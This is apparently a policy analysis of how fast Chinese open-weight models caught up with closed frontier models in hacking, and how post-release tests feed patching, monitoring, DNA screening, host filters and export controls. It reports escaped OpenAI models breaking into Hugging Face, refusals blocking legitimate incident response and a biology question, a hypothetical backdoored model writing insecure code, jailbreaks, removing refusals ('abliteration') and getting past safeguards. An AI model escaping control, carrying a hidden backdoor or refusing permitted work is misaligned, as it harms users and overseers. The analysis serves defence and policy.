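### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 in 143 days

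Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate." Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later, on August 28.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close at building exploits. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit almost as often as Mythos Preview did. CAISI measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and later about 61 percent for GLM-5.3, although the second figure takes the best of three attempts and may not be strictly comparable. Less evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 is as good at long attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), while GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 simulated attacks in Irregular's tests.

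Suppose a government official had used the published lags to guess when an open model would match Mythos Preview. UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would have given a date between August 7 and November 7, and GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that period. The older estimate of 6 to 10 months would have given October 7 at the earliest. CAISI's eight-month lag, which was not meant for hacking alone, would have given December 7, more than three months too late. This is one case, and UK AISI did not offer its figure as a forecast, but it suggests planning for the short end of the range.

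Similar skill became available sooner than the weights did. By April 30, 23 days after the announcement, UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. UK AISI got around GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours, so a skilled attacker may have waited less than a month for similar help, although OpenAI could still watch for misuse and close accounts. The 143 days measure the time until similar help was available that nobody could monitor or cut off.

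### What defenders found and fixed in that time

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. About 50 partners, most of them companies and organizations that maintain widely used software, use it to scan their own code. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers.

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A flaw in the open-source encryption library wolfSSL would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's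 maintainers fixed the flaw more than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Progress on open-source software as a whole was much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the dashboard's first figures for reports and patches in May, shown in the first row below. The middle row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which reviewed the data on September 8. Those figures probably come from the dashboard's August 26 update (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), two days before the weight release. The last row is from the November dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

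| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| About August 26 | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

When the public could first download GLM-5.3, maintainers had patched about one in six of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of what its models had flagged. The number of patches grew by roughly three a day both before and after August 26. The bottleneck is human labor, because people have to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

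The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, judges the program harshly. Its article *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes by November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this against Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 is the number marked as fixed in a separate public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

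Other criticisms are harder to dismiss. Claude rated 91.5 percent of one group of flaws as high or critical in severity, but the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. That could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that they were fixed in time. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check this. If Schneier is right, the special access was less useful than Anthropic suggests, but defenders without it could also have started looking for flaws with other models.

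Both sides are relying on incomplete data. The dashboard omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. Companies that own their code can also patch it faster. Customers used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than the open-source maintainers managed in seven months. The backlog is also less alarming than it looks, because outside security firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the possible flaws by November, and many of the rest may be duplicates or harmless.

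Early access to GLM-5.3 would have added little to this repair work. Four more weeks at three patches a day would have produced about 85 patches, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. The warning from Mythos Preview came early enough to be useful for repairing software, but it left much too little time to finish the repairs.

### What a matching score leaves out

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but nobody could have predicted its safeguards from that. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of 10 tasks that asked for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese ones. It resisted all 31 publicly known attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through the material it reads.

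Not knowing this matters little to defenders who worry about criminals with their own copies. Such criminals can remove the safeguards anyway, so the older closed model's capabilities are the right thing to prepare for. It matters more to a company that wants to run the model in its own products and needs to know how easily an outsider could hijack it.

Models with the same score can also behave differently. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 broke Irregular's rule against writing out code from memory. Testers would not have learned to expect this from studying Mythos Preview.

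Deliberate tampering is the extreme case. If a developer secretly trained a model to write slightly insecure code for users in one country, the model could still score the same as an unaltered one on every benchmark in this section, and so have the same measured lag. Only examining that particular model could expose the change.

### Different lags for different skills

UK AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, and even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 overall, but GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one set, where those American models did better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but still generalize less well than closed ones. Clark has a stake in this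 because Anthropic sells closed models, but UK AISI's results are consistent with his view.

Training data may explain some of the variation. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the leading American companies pay very large sums for new practice tasks, which follower companies, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. This helps the followers catch up in programming, where good practice material is plentiful. Lambert expects them to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and health care, but acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet. A single estimate of the lag could therefore be too short for some dangers and too long for others.

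The lag can also disappear. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. No closed model in that comparison had reached GLM-5.3's score, so none had provided a warning of it. Mythos 5 was still far ahead on building exploits, scoring 78.0 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4. If a Chinese developer took a clear lead in some dangerous skill, foreign governments would have no older American model to learn from, and early access to the Chinese model would become much more valuable.

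Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. UK AISI found that it was shrinking for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the overall lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Both could be right, since Chinese developers may be catching up at hacking while falling behind in other areas.

### Who receives the warning

Only people who know what an older closed model can do get any warning from it. About 50 organizations got access to Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for roughly 150 more in June. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it. A regional hospital, or a government without a testing institute that American companies trust, had to rely on what those with access chose to publish. Anthropic withholds the details of a software flaw until users have had time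 to update, which is sensible but means outsiders learn about the danger late and in general terms.

Most organizations benefit from patches only if they install them, and Anthropic's count of patches does not measure how many users have done so. Delay has become more dangerous because GLM-5.3 appears able to help attackers turn a published patch into an attack on users who have not installed it. The model scored high on ExploitBench, where each task includes the patch that fixes the flaw.

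## Using later findings to strengthen domestic safeguards

A country that cannot change GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can still make them harder to use for harm. Software makers can repair flaws faster, network owners can watch for automated attacks, DNA manufacturers can check their orders, and cloud companies can put filters around the Chinese models they host. In the formula above, these measures account for much of W, the share of the harm that people other than the developer prevent because of a finding.

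Late tests could help with all four, but no public account appears to show a test of a released Chinese model leading to a specific improvement in any of them. The documented improvements followed real attacks or tests of American models.

### Software repairs and monitoring

GLM-5.3 appears to be good at turning patches into attacks, which gives people who maintain computer systems a good reason to install patches within days instead of waiting for the next monthly update. But a hospital cannot use a test on browser software to decide which of its own systems to fix first. The best-documented repair campaign, Project Glasswing, grew out of Anthropic's work on its own model.

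Axios reports that Z.ai itself has offered to have a GLM model scan open-source maintainers' public code for bugs. Maintainers may get useful reports, but Z.ai would presumably learn of each flaw before users had a fix.

Monitoring matters more once attackers run their own models and no longer leave the provider logs that Saxe described. The victim's network may then hold the only record defenders can get.

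Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company caught such an attack. In the July break-in, OpenAI's escaped models carried out many thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate suspicious events from routine activity, and it detected the intrusion from the links between those events. The company then improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

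That change came only in response to an attack. Published tests would have been a weaker basis for it, because UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network with no active defenders. Their results measure how far the model gets, but not how easily someone could notice it. Testers could help defenders more by recording which alarms a model sets off and sharing those records with companies that make detection software.

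### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

After Hugging Face detected the break-in, its security team had to work out what the attacker had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the provider's safeguards blocked the requests.

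The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had reached, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face distributes open models, so the story suits its business. But it also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing that experience with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls that overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it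 didn’t*. He argues that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The break-in shows that an open model can help a well-staffed technology company, but it is weak evidence that one would help a hospital.

American providers could reduce the problem by vetting incident responders in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own servers before an attack. Late tests are useful for that check because an attacker can plant instructions in the logs the model will read, and a responder needs to know how easily someone could hijack the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the American ones. The result is still relevant, although CAISI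 tested emails, calendar entries and documents rather than attack logs. It came out the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, too late to inform the choice of model.

### What the biology tests measured

Biology is a good test of how much domestic measures can achieve, because a person with dangerous instructions still has to obtain materials and make them work in a laboratory. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model fully complied more often and gave more relevant detail than the American models, with or without a publicly known jailbreak, although it complied less often than the other Chinese models.

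CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, while the American models had the filters that ordinary users face. The gap between their results therefore reflects the options available to someone looking for help. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' own training, or how Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not use, would respond.

CAISI also graded answers on compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer could score as dangerous. On the other hand, CAISI did not test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

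SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both fields, but the hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must be less certain if the benchmark was incomplete.

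GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of its exploit requests, which stated no bad purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the exploit requests. If so, GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on how a request is worded, and a criminal can avoid them by leaving out the motive.

It is much less clear how much these answers would help someone build a weapon. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some of them with help from mid-2025 language models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models. But so many people in both groups failed to complete the full procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and there were signs of benefit on some individual steps. The models are also now more than a year old.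 The danger therefore remains uncertain, and the trial is a poor reason to dismiss it.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model the customer used, even if the customer ran it offline with its refusals removed. They fail if the customer can disguise the order or find a manufacturer that does not check.

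For these companies, the most important finding is therefore whether a model helps people evade screening. *BioTIER* and a separate test by SecureBio, the American biosecurity organization that developed *BioTIER*, both include requests for such help among their highest-risk topics. The separate test led to the clearest case of a biology finding changing a model.

SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused to help with evading screening when OpenAI's biology filters were switched off. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI launched the model publicly on November 17.

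The public would probably have had some protection anyway, because every version with the full production safeguards refused these requests throughout. Built-in refusals matter more for a model with published weights, and testing late cannot add them to copies already downloaded.

Testing a model after release could still help DNA manufacturers. If GLM-5.3 produced a method for disguising an order, testers could share it privately with manufacturers, and each could check whether its screening software detects orders disguised that way. Manufacturers need to see the methods and know whether they work, so a published refusal rate is not enough. There appears to be no public case of a manufacturer changing its screening because of a test of a Chinese model.

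The table traces each biology finding to the people who could use it.

| Finding | Who could act on it, and how | What they would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models (CAISI) | Cloud hosts could add a biology filter | Whether the answers are correct |
| GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (SaferAI) | Cloud hosts could verify users who want advanced biology help | How much the answers help a novice |
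| Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed (CAISI) | Cloud hosts could spend less effort on known jailbreak phrases and more on checking answers | Whether new jailbreaks work better |
| An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening (SecureBio) | DNA manufacturers could try the same methods on their own software | Whether the methods work and whether Chinese models also suggest them |

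### Filters added by cloud hosts

Many people use Chinese models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. A filter at the host can therefore reach a lot of users.

The host has to supply that filter, since the weights contain only what the model learned in training. It can add a separate classifier, such as Shieldstral, a small model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not seem to cover open models so far, so American hosts appear to be deciding for themselves how much to filter.

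A host can use test results to decide where to put its effort. SaferAI's and CAISI's results suggest that a filter that screens for stated bad intentions would miss much of the dangerous work. For tasks that an agent carries out over many steps, the host would do better to check what the agent is doing. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in isolation.

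Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is another lead for hosts. The cloud company commissioned the study from Superagent, which found all three open models less safe than Claude Opus 4.8, partly because of what they exposed in their written reasoning. A host that checks only the final answer could miss harmful material in the reasoning, so it should filter that too or hide it. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject, but its study shows that a host may be willing to pay for testing. No host is known to have tightened its filters because of a published test.

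The filters' effect is uncertain. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with K3 on another company's servers, which did not. But the model's reasoning was on in one setup and off in the other, so some of the differences may not be due to the filter. Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model with and without a provider's safeguards is better evidence that safeguards can change a model's behavior, but it does not show that they stop biological misuse.

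Filters can also drive away honest users. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a question about using the chemical saponin to break open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was a single question, but researchers who get such refusals will look for a host without the filter.

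Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions for *BioTIER*, by Marshall and colleagues, and sorted them by danger. They placed 249 in the group that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, such as how to obtain dangerous live pathogens. Another 149 cover risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and 144 are harmless enough for everyone. A host could use these groups to make its filters and user checks more precise, then measure both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

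Hosts would have to repeat the test, because a model's behavior can change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most scores barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless questions to about 57 percent.

### Why a host's filter does not bind everyone

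A host's filter runs only on that host's servers. A competing host can offer the same model without it, and someone with suitable hardware can run the model with no filter.

That person can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, which CTC Sentinel (2026) calls "abliteration." Only one person needs to do this, because others can then download the altered copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards. Z.ai co-wrote this framework, so the company publicly accepts that a model's safeguards may not last once its weights are released.

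In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the scores of 52 models differed by more than 90 points. Users who never download a model can still try another hosted model when one refuses a question, or split a dangerous project into pieces and give each piece to a model that will answer it. A shared minimum standard for American hosts would make this harder, but it would not cover hosts abroad.

Hardware requirements do leave some people dependent on hosted models, where filters can apply. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering them takes substantial computing power and skill. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200 chips, which suggests that a criminal company could manage it but most curious teenagers could not. Filters at large hosts are therefore worth having against casual misuse, but they offer little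 protection from a capable group.

### Whether protection arrives in time

Safeguards improved fastest where one organization controlled the system. OpenAI supplied updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra seven days after SecureBio's preliminary report. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials the same week it detected the break-in. Repairs that depend on many separate people take much longer, as the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software shows.

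There is less evidence about how soon misuse follows a release. In the second week of August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The report came about eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.2, but Axios does not name the model behind the agents, and it may have been an older one. The case confirms that attackers use such tools, but not how quickly they adopt a new model. There appears to be no public case of anyone using a Chinese model in a biological attack, so there is no interval to measure.

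Hugging Face was using GLM-5.2 defensively in a real incident within 30 days of the model's release, the best-dated case of a new Chinese model being used in a real incident. CAISI published its findings on day 31. An attacker with similar skills and hardware could have moved just as fast, so a country may well start too late if it waits for the test report before screening DNA orders, speeding up its patches or having staff monitor alerts at weekends. These measures work against many models and can be put in place before a release. Late findings are better suited to adjusting them, for example by giving DNA manufacturers a new evasion method to check for or showing a host which requests its filter misses.

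## Using later findings in export and technology policy

Governments can also use post-release tests to decide which technology to sell abroad and which foreign technology to allow at home. In the United States, tests of released Chinese models have supplied arguments for such decisions, but there appears to be no public case of a test leading the government to impose or lift a trade restriction.

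In one case, the policy came before the tests, because the 2025 US AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST published the resulting *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

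Ten weeks later, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. That decision may still have been consistent with the evaluation, because a test result can inform several decisions without determining any of them.

| Decision | What a test of a released model can show | What it cannot show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
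| Limits on chip sales to China | How capable the model is | Whose chips trained it, or what the developer could have built with more | Sales of some chips eased in January, rented access tightened in November |
| Limits on copying American models | Similarities to another model's answers | How much copying took place, or whether anyone intended it | Accusations and a federal advisory, but no known sanctions |
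| Limits on foreign access to American models | Whether foreigners can download something as good | What foreigners would do with the American model | June order lifted, but the government still influences who gets new models first |
| Limits on Chinese models at home | Weak safeguards and openness to hijacking | What users would switch to after a ban | Disclosure rule under discussion, no general ban |

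### Chip sales

The January 2026 rule that carried out Trump's H200 decision replaced near-automatic refusal of licenses with case-by-case review by the Commerce Department for chips up to a set performance limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold to American customers and requires Chinese buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips, but its explanation cites no test of an AI model, although CAISI had published its DeepSeek results less than four months earlier.

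The rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want chips for data centers in most other countries, but a company can rent computing power from someone else's data center instead. In July, the White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026, *White House*). CAISI could not have settled this by testing K3. A model's weights may contain clues about the type of hardware used to train it, but they do not record where the chips were or who owned them.

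On November 15 the Commerce Department released an interim rule on renting chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives preventing circumvention as the reason and mentions no model test. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes both limits on chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and new license requirements for five other countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work, so Commerce, which houses CAISI, did not lead it.

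Kimi K3 may still have influenced the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August, a few weeks after K3's launch, that officials were drafting it. But the rule addresses rented chips, the problem in the White House's accusation, rather than anything UK AISI and CAISI measured.

The rule is likely to affect Moonshot more directly than Z.ai. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire says the White House has accused Moonshot of having banned chips in Thailand. If the accusation is true and the rule covers that arrangement, Moonshot could lose computing power for its next model. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and there is less public evidence that it depends on data centers abroad.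 Neither company's published models would be affected, because other companies can keep hosting K3 and GLM-5.3 on their own chips.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one such chokepoint. McGuire notes that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and runs on specialized chips, almost all of them from American companies.

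### Copying through distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. American companies distill their own models, but their terms of service forbid competitors from doing so. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

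The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the joint British and American test supports the accusation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have learned little about writing exploits. This explanation is plausible, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had given it little hacking practice.

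McGuire also cites the fact that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and that its style resembles Fable's. But people post Claude's answers all over the internet, so K3 could have picked up some of this without deliberate copying. Fable 5 had also been publicly available for less than a month in total when K3 launched, so Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stage of K3's training, but hardly in all of it.

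The records of American companies are better evidence because they can show who sent requests and how many. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. On September 8, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities this way. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

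Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration would investigate and could impose sanctions. By mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic acted sooner, with measures such as stopping users from editing the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. It could do this without proving where K3's abilities came from.

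### Foreign access to American models

A reported flaw led to one trade restriction, the June 12 order that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the flaw was in an American model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that export law fits such cases badly because the weights usually stay on servers in the United States and foreigners only use them from abroad.

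Testing Chinese models after release can help officials judge how long a limit on foreign access to an American model would be useful. If foreigners can soon download an equally capable model, the limit protects very little. The Commerce Department already takes a similar view of some chip-related goods, reviewing applications case by case when an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function. GLM-5.2, which came out four days after the June order, matched only an older American model in hacking, but by late August GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. An official with both results could have concluded that limiting foreign access to Mythos Preview's exploit skills made sense in June but had lost much of its value by September.

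The tests do not measure the damage caused by limiting foreign access to American models. Lawfare reports that after the June order, Japan's Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," and the American defense contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models. Limits on foreign access can therefore push customers toward open-weight models, many of them Chinese. They can also weaken the early warning that defenders get from closed models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, an unnamed security researcher described using American frontier models to anticipate new threats and worried that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to do so.

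### Chinese models at home

The administration was reportedly interested in regulating open-weight models but had apparently produced no general rule by early December. Officials and members of Congress had instead turned to smaller measures aimed at Chinese models.

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That article suggests a listing would effectively block American access to their technology. However, Z.ai is on the list and Hugging Face ran the company's GLM-5.2 model on its own hardware, which casts doubt on this claim. In July officials were also weighing purchasing restrictions and security warnings.

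That month, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. McGuire said soon after that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such and the discussion was about Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

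Reuters reported in November that Treasury and White House officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A disclosure rule would at least make late tests more useful, because a warning about Qwen matters more if people know which companies run it. The two House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

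Their report, published on November 20, relies more on test results than the chip rules do. The committees conclude from NIST's and Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3's hacking skill that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They had opened the investigation in April, months before anyone tested GLM-5.3, so the test results strengthened a case that the committees were already making.

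The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of actual misuse than any benchmark score, although it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed with a different model.

A test also cannot show what a ban would achieve. Criminals would ignore it, and law-abiding companies would have to find a replacement. The committees acknowledge that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison supports acting early, but a company can often replace a hosted model more easily than a telephone network, especially if it planned for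 the change.

### One lag, opposite conclusions

People on different sides of the chip debate can use the same estimate of the capability lag. The table shows how.

| Test result | Argument for tighter chip controls | Argument for looser chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Large lag | The controls work and should stay | Chinese models are no threat, so American companies are losing sales for nothing |
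| Small lag | China is catching up, so the government should close the loopholes | The controls have failed and only encourage China to make its own chips |

Arguments made in practice follow this pattern. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the United States had only a six- to nine-month lead. McGuire puts the gap at six to eight months, citing the K3 test, and argues for cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an average lag of seven months in testimony to the House Select Committee in April and hoped for "decisive congressional action." Chinese experts interviewed for *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) said that restrictions would not halt China's technological progress.

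To know whether chip controls work, officials would have to estimate what the lag would have been without them. Suppose the actual lag is six months. If it would have been two months without the controls, they gained four months; if it would have been six anyway, they gained nothing. Testing can measure only the actual lag. Estimating the lag without controls requires evidence about how many chips Chinese companies have, how they got them and what they would have done with more.

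Hacking scores are a particularly poor guide to whether export controls are working. Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill by training an existing architecture further, which may have taken much less computing power than building a new model from scratch. Chinese models could therefore lag only slightly in hacking even if the controls were holding them back in general. Distillation has a similar effect, because a company that copies part of its training needs fewer chips for that part.

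If Moonshot's next model comes late or falls further behind in several fields, the November rule may be part of the reason. But Moonshot could also have made a bad technical choice, or American companies could have sped up. Comparing Moonshot with Chinese companies that never rented chips abroad would help separate these causes, but it would require information that companies have good reason to hide.

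### Whether controls discourage cooperation on testing

Critics also argue that trade restrictions make Chinese developers less willing to work with American institutions. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher in Beijing, said in the state-run Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) that American accusations and threats of sanctions would "complicate the global environment for technological cooperation." Zhou was not discussing tests, but the argument applies to them. A developer that showed CAISI an unreleased model would be showing it to the department that licenses exports of American chips to China. This could lead to new controls if the model did well, or to a press release about American dominance if it did poorly.

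Supporters of controls can reply that looser rules have not brought cooperation either. After the January rule eased chip sales, DeepSeek released V4 Pro and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without any known early access for foreign testers. Belfield's plan to offer chips in return for testing also works only if the United States controls their export. And in August, a few weeks after the accusations against Moonshot, Z.ai still delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work.

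The reply is stronger for now, since there was no cooperation to lose. But the January rule provides only limited evidence of what looser controls can do, because it covered only some chips, came with many conditions and was never offered in exchange for access. Controls could do more harm if the two governments began serious negotiations about testing. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold talks on AI in September.

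### When the tester also promotes domestic products

The Commerce Department tests Chinese models through CAISI, controls exports to Chinese companies and promotes American technology. When it announced the November rule, it declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology." CAISI is also the American AI industry's main government contact, and NIST calls it a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

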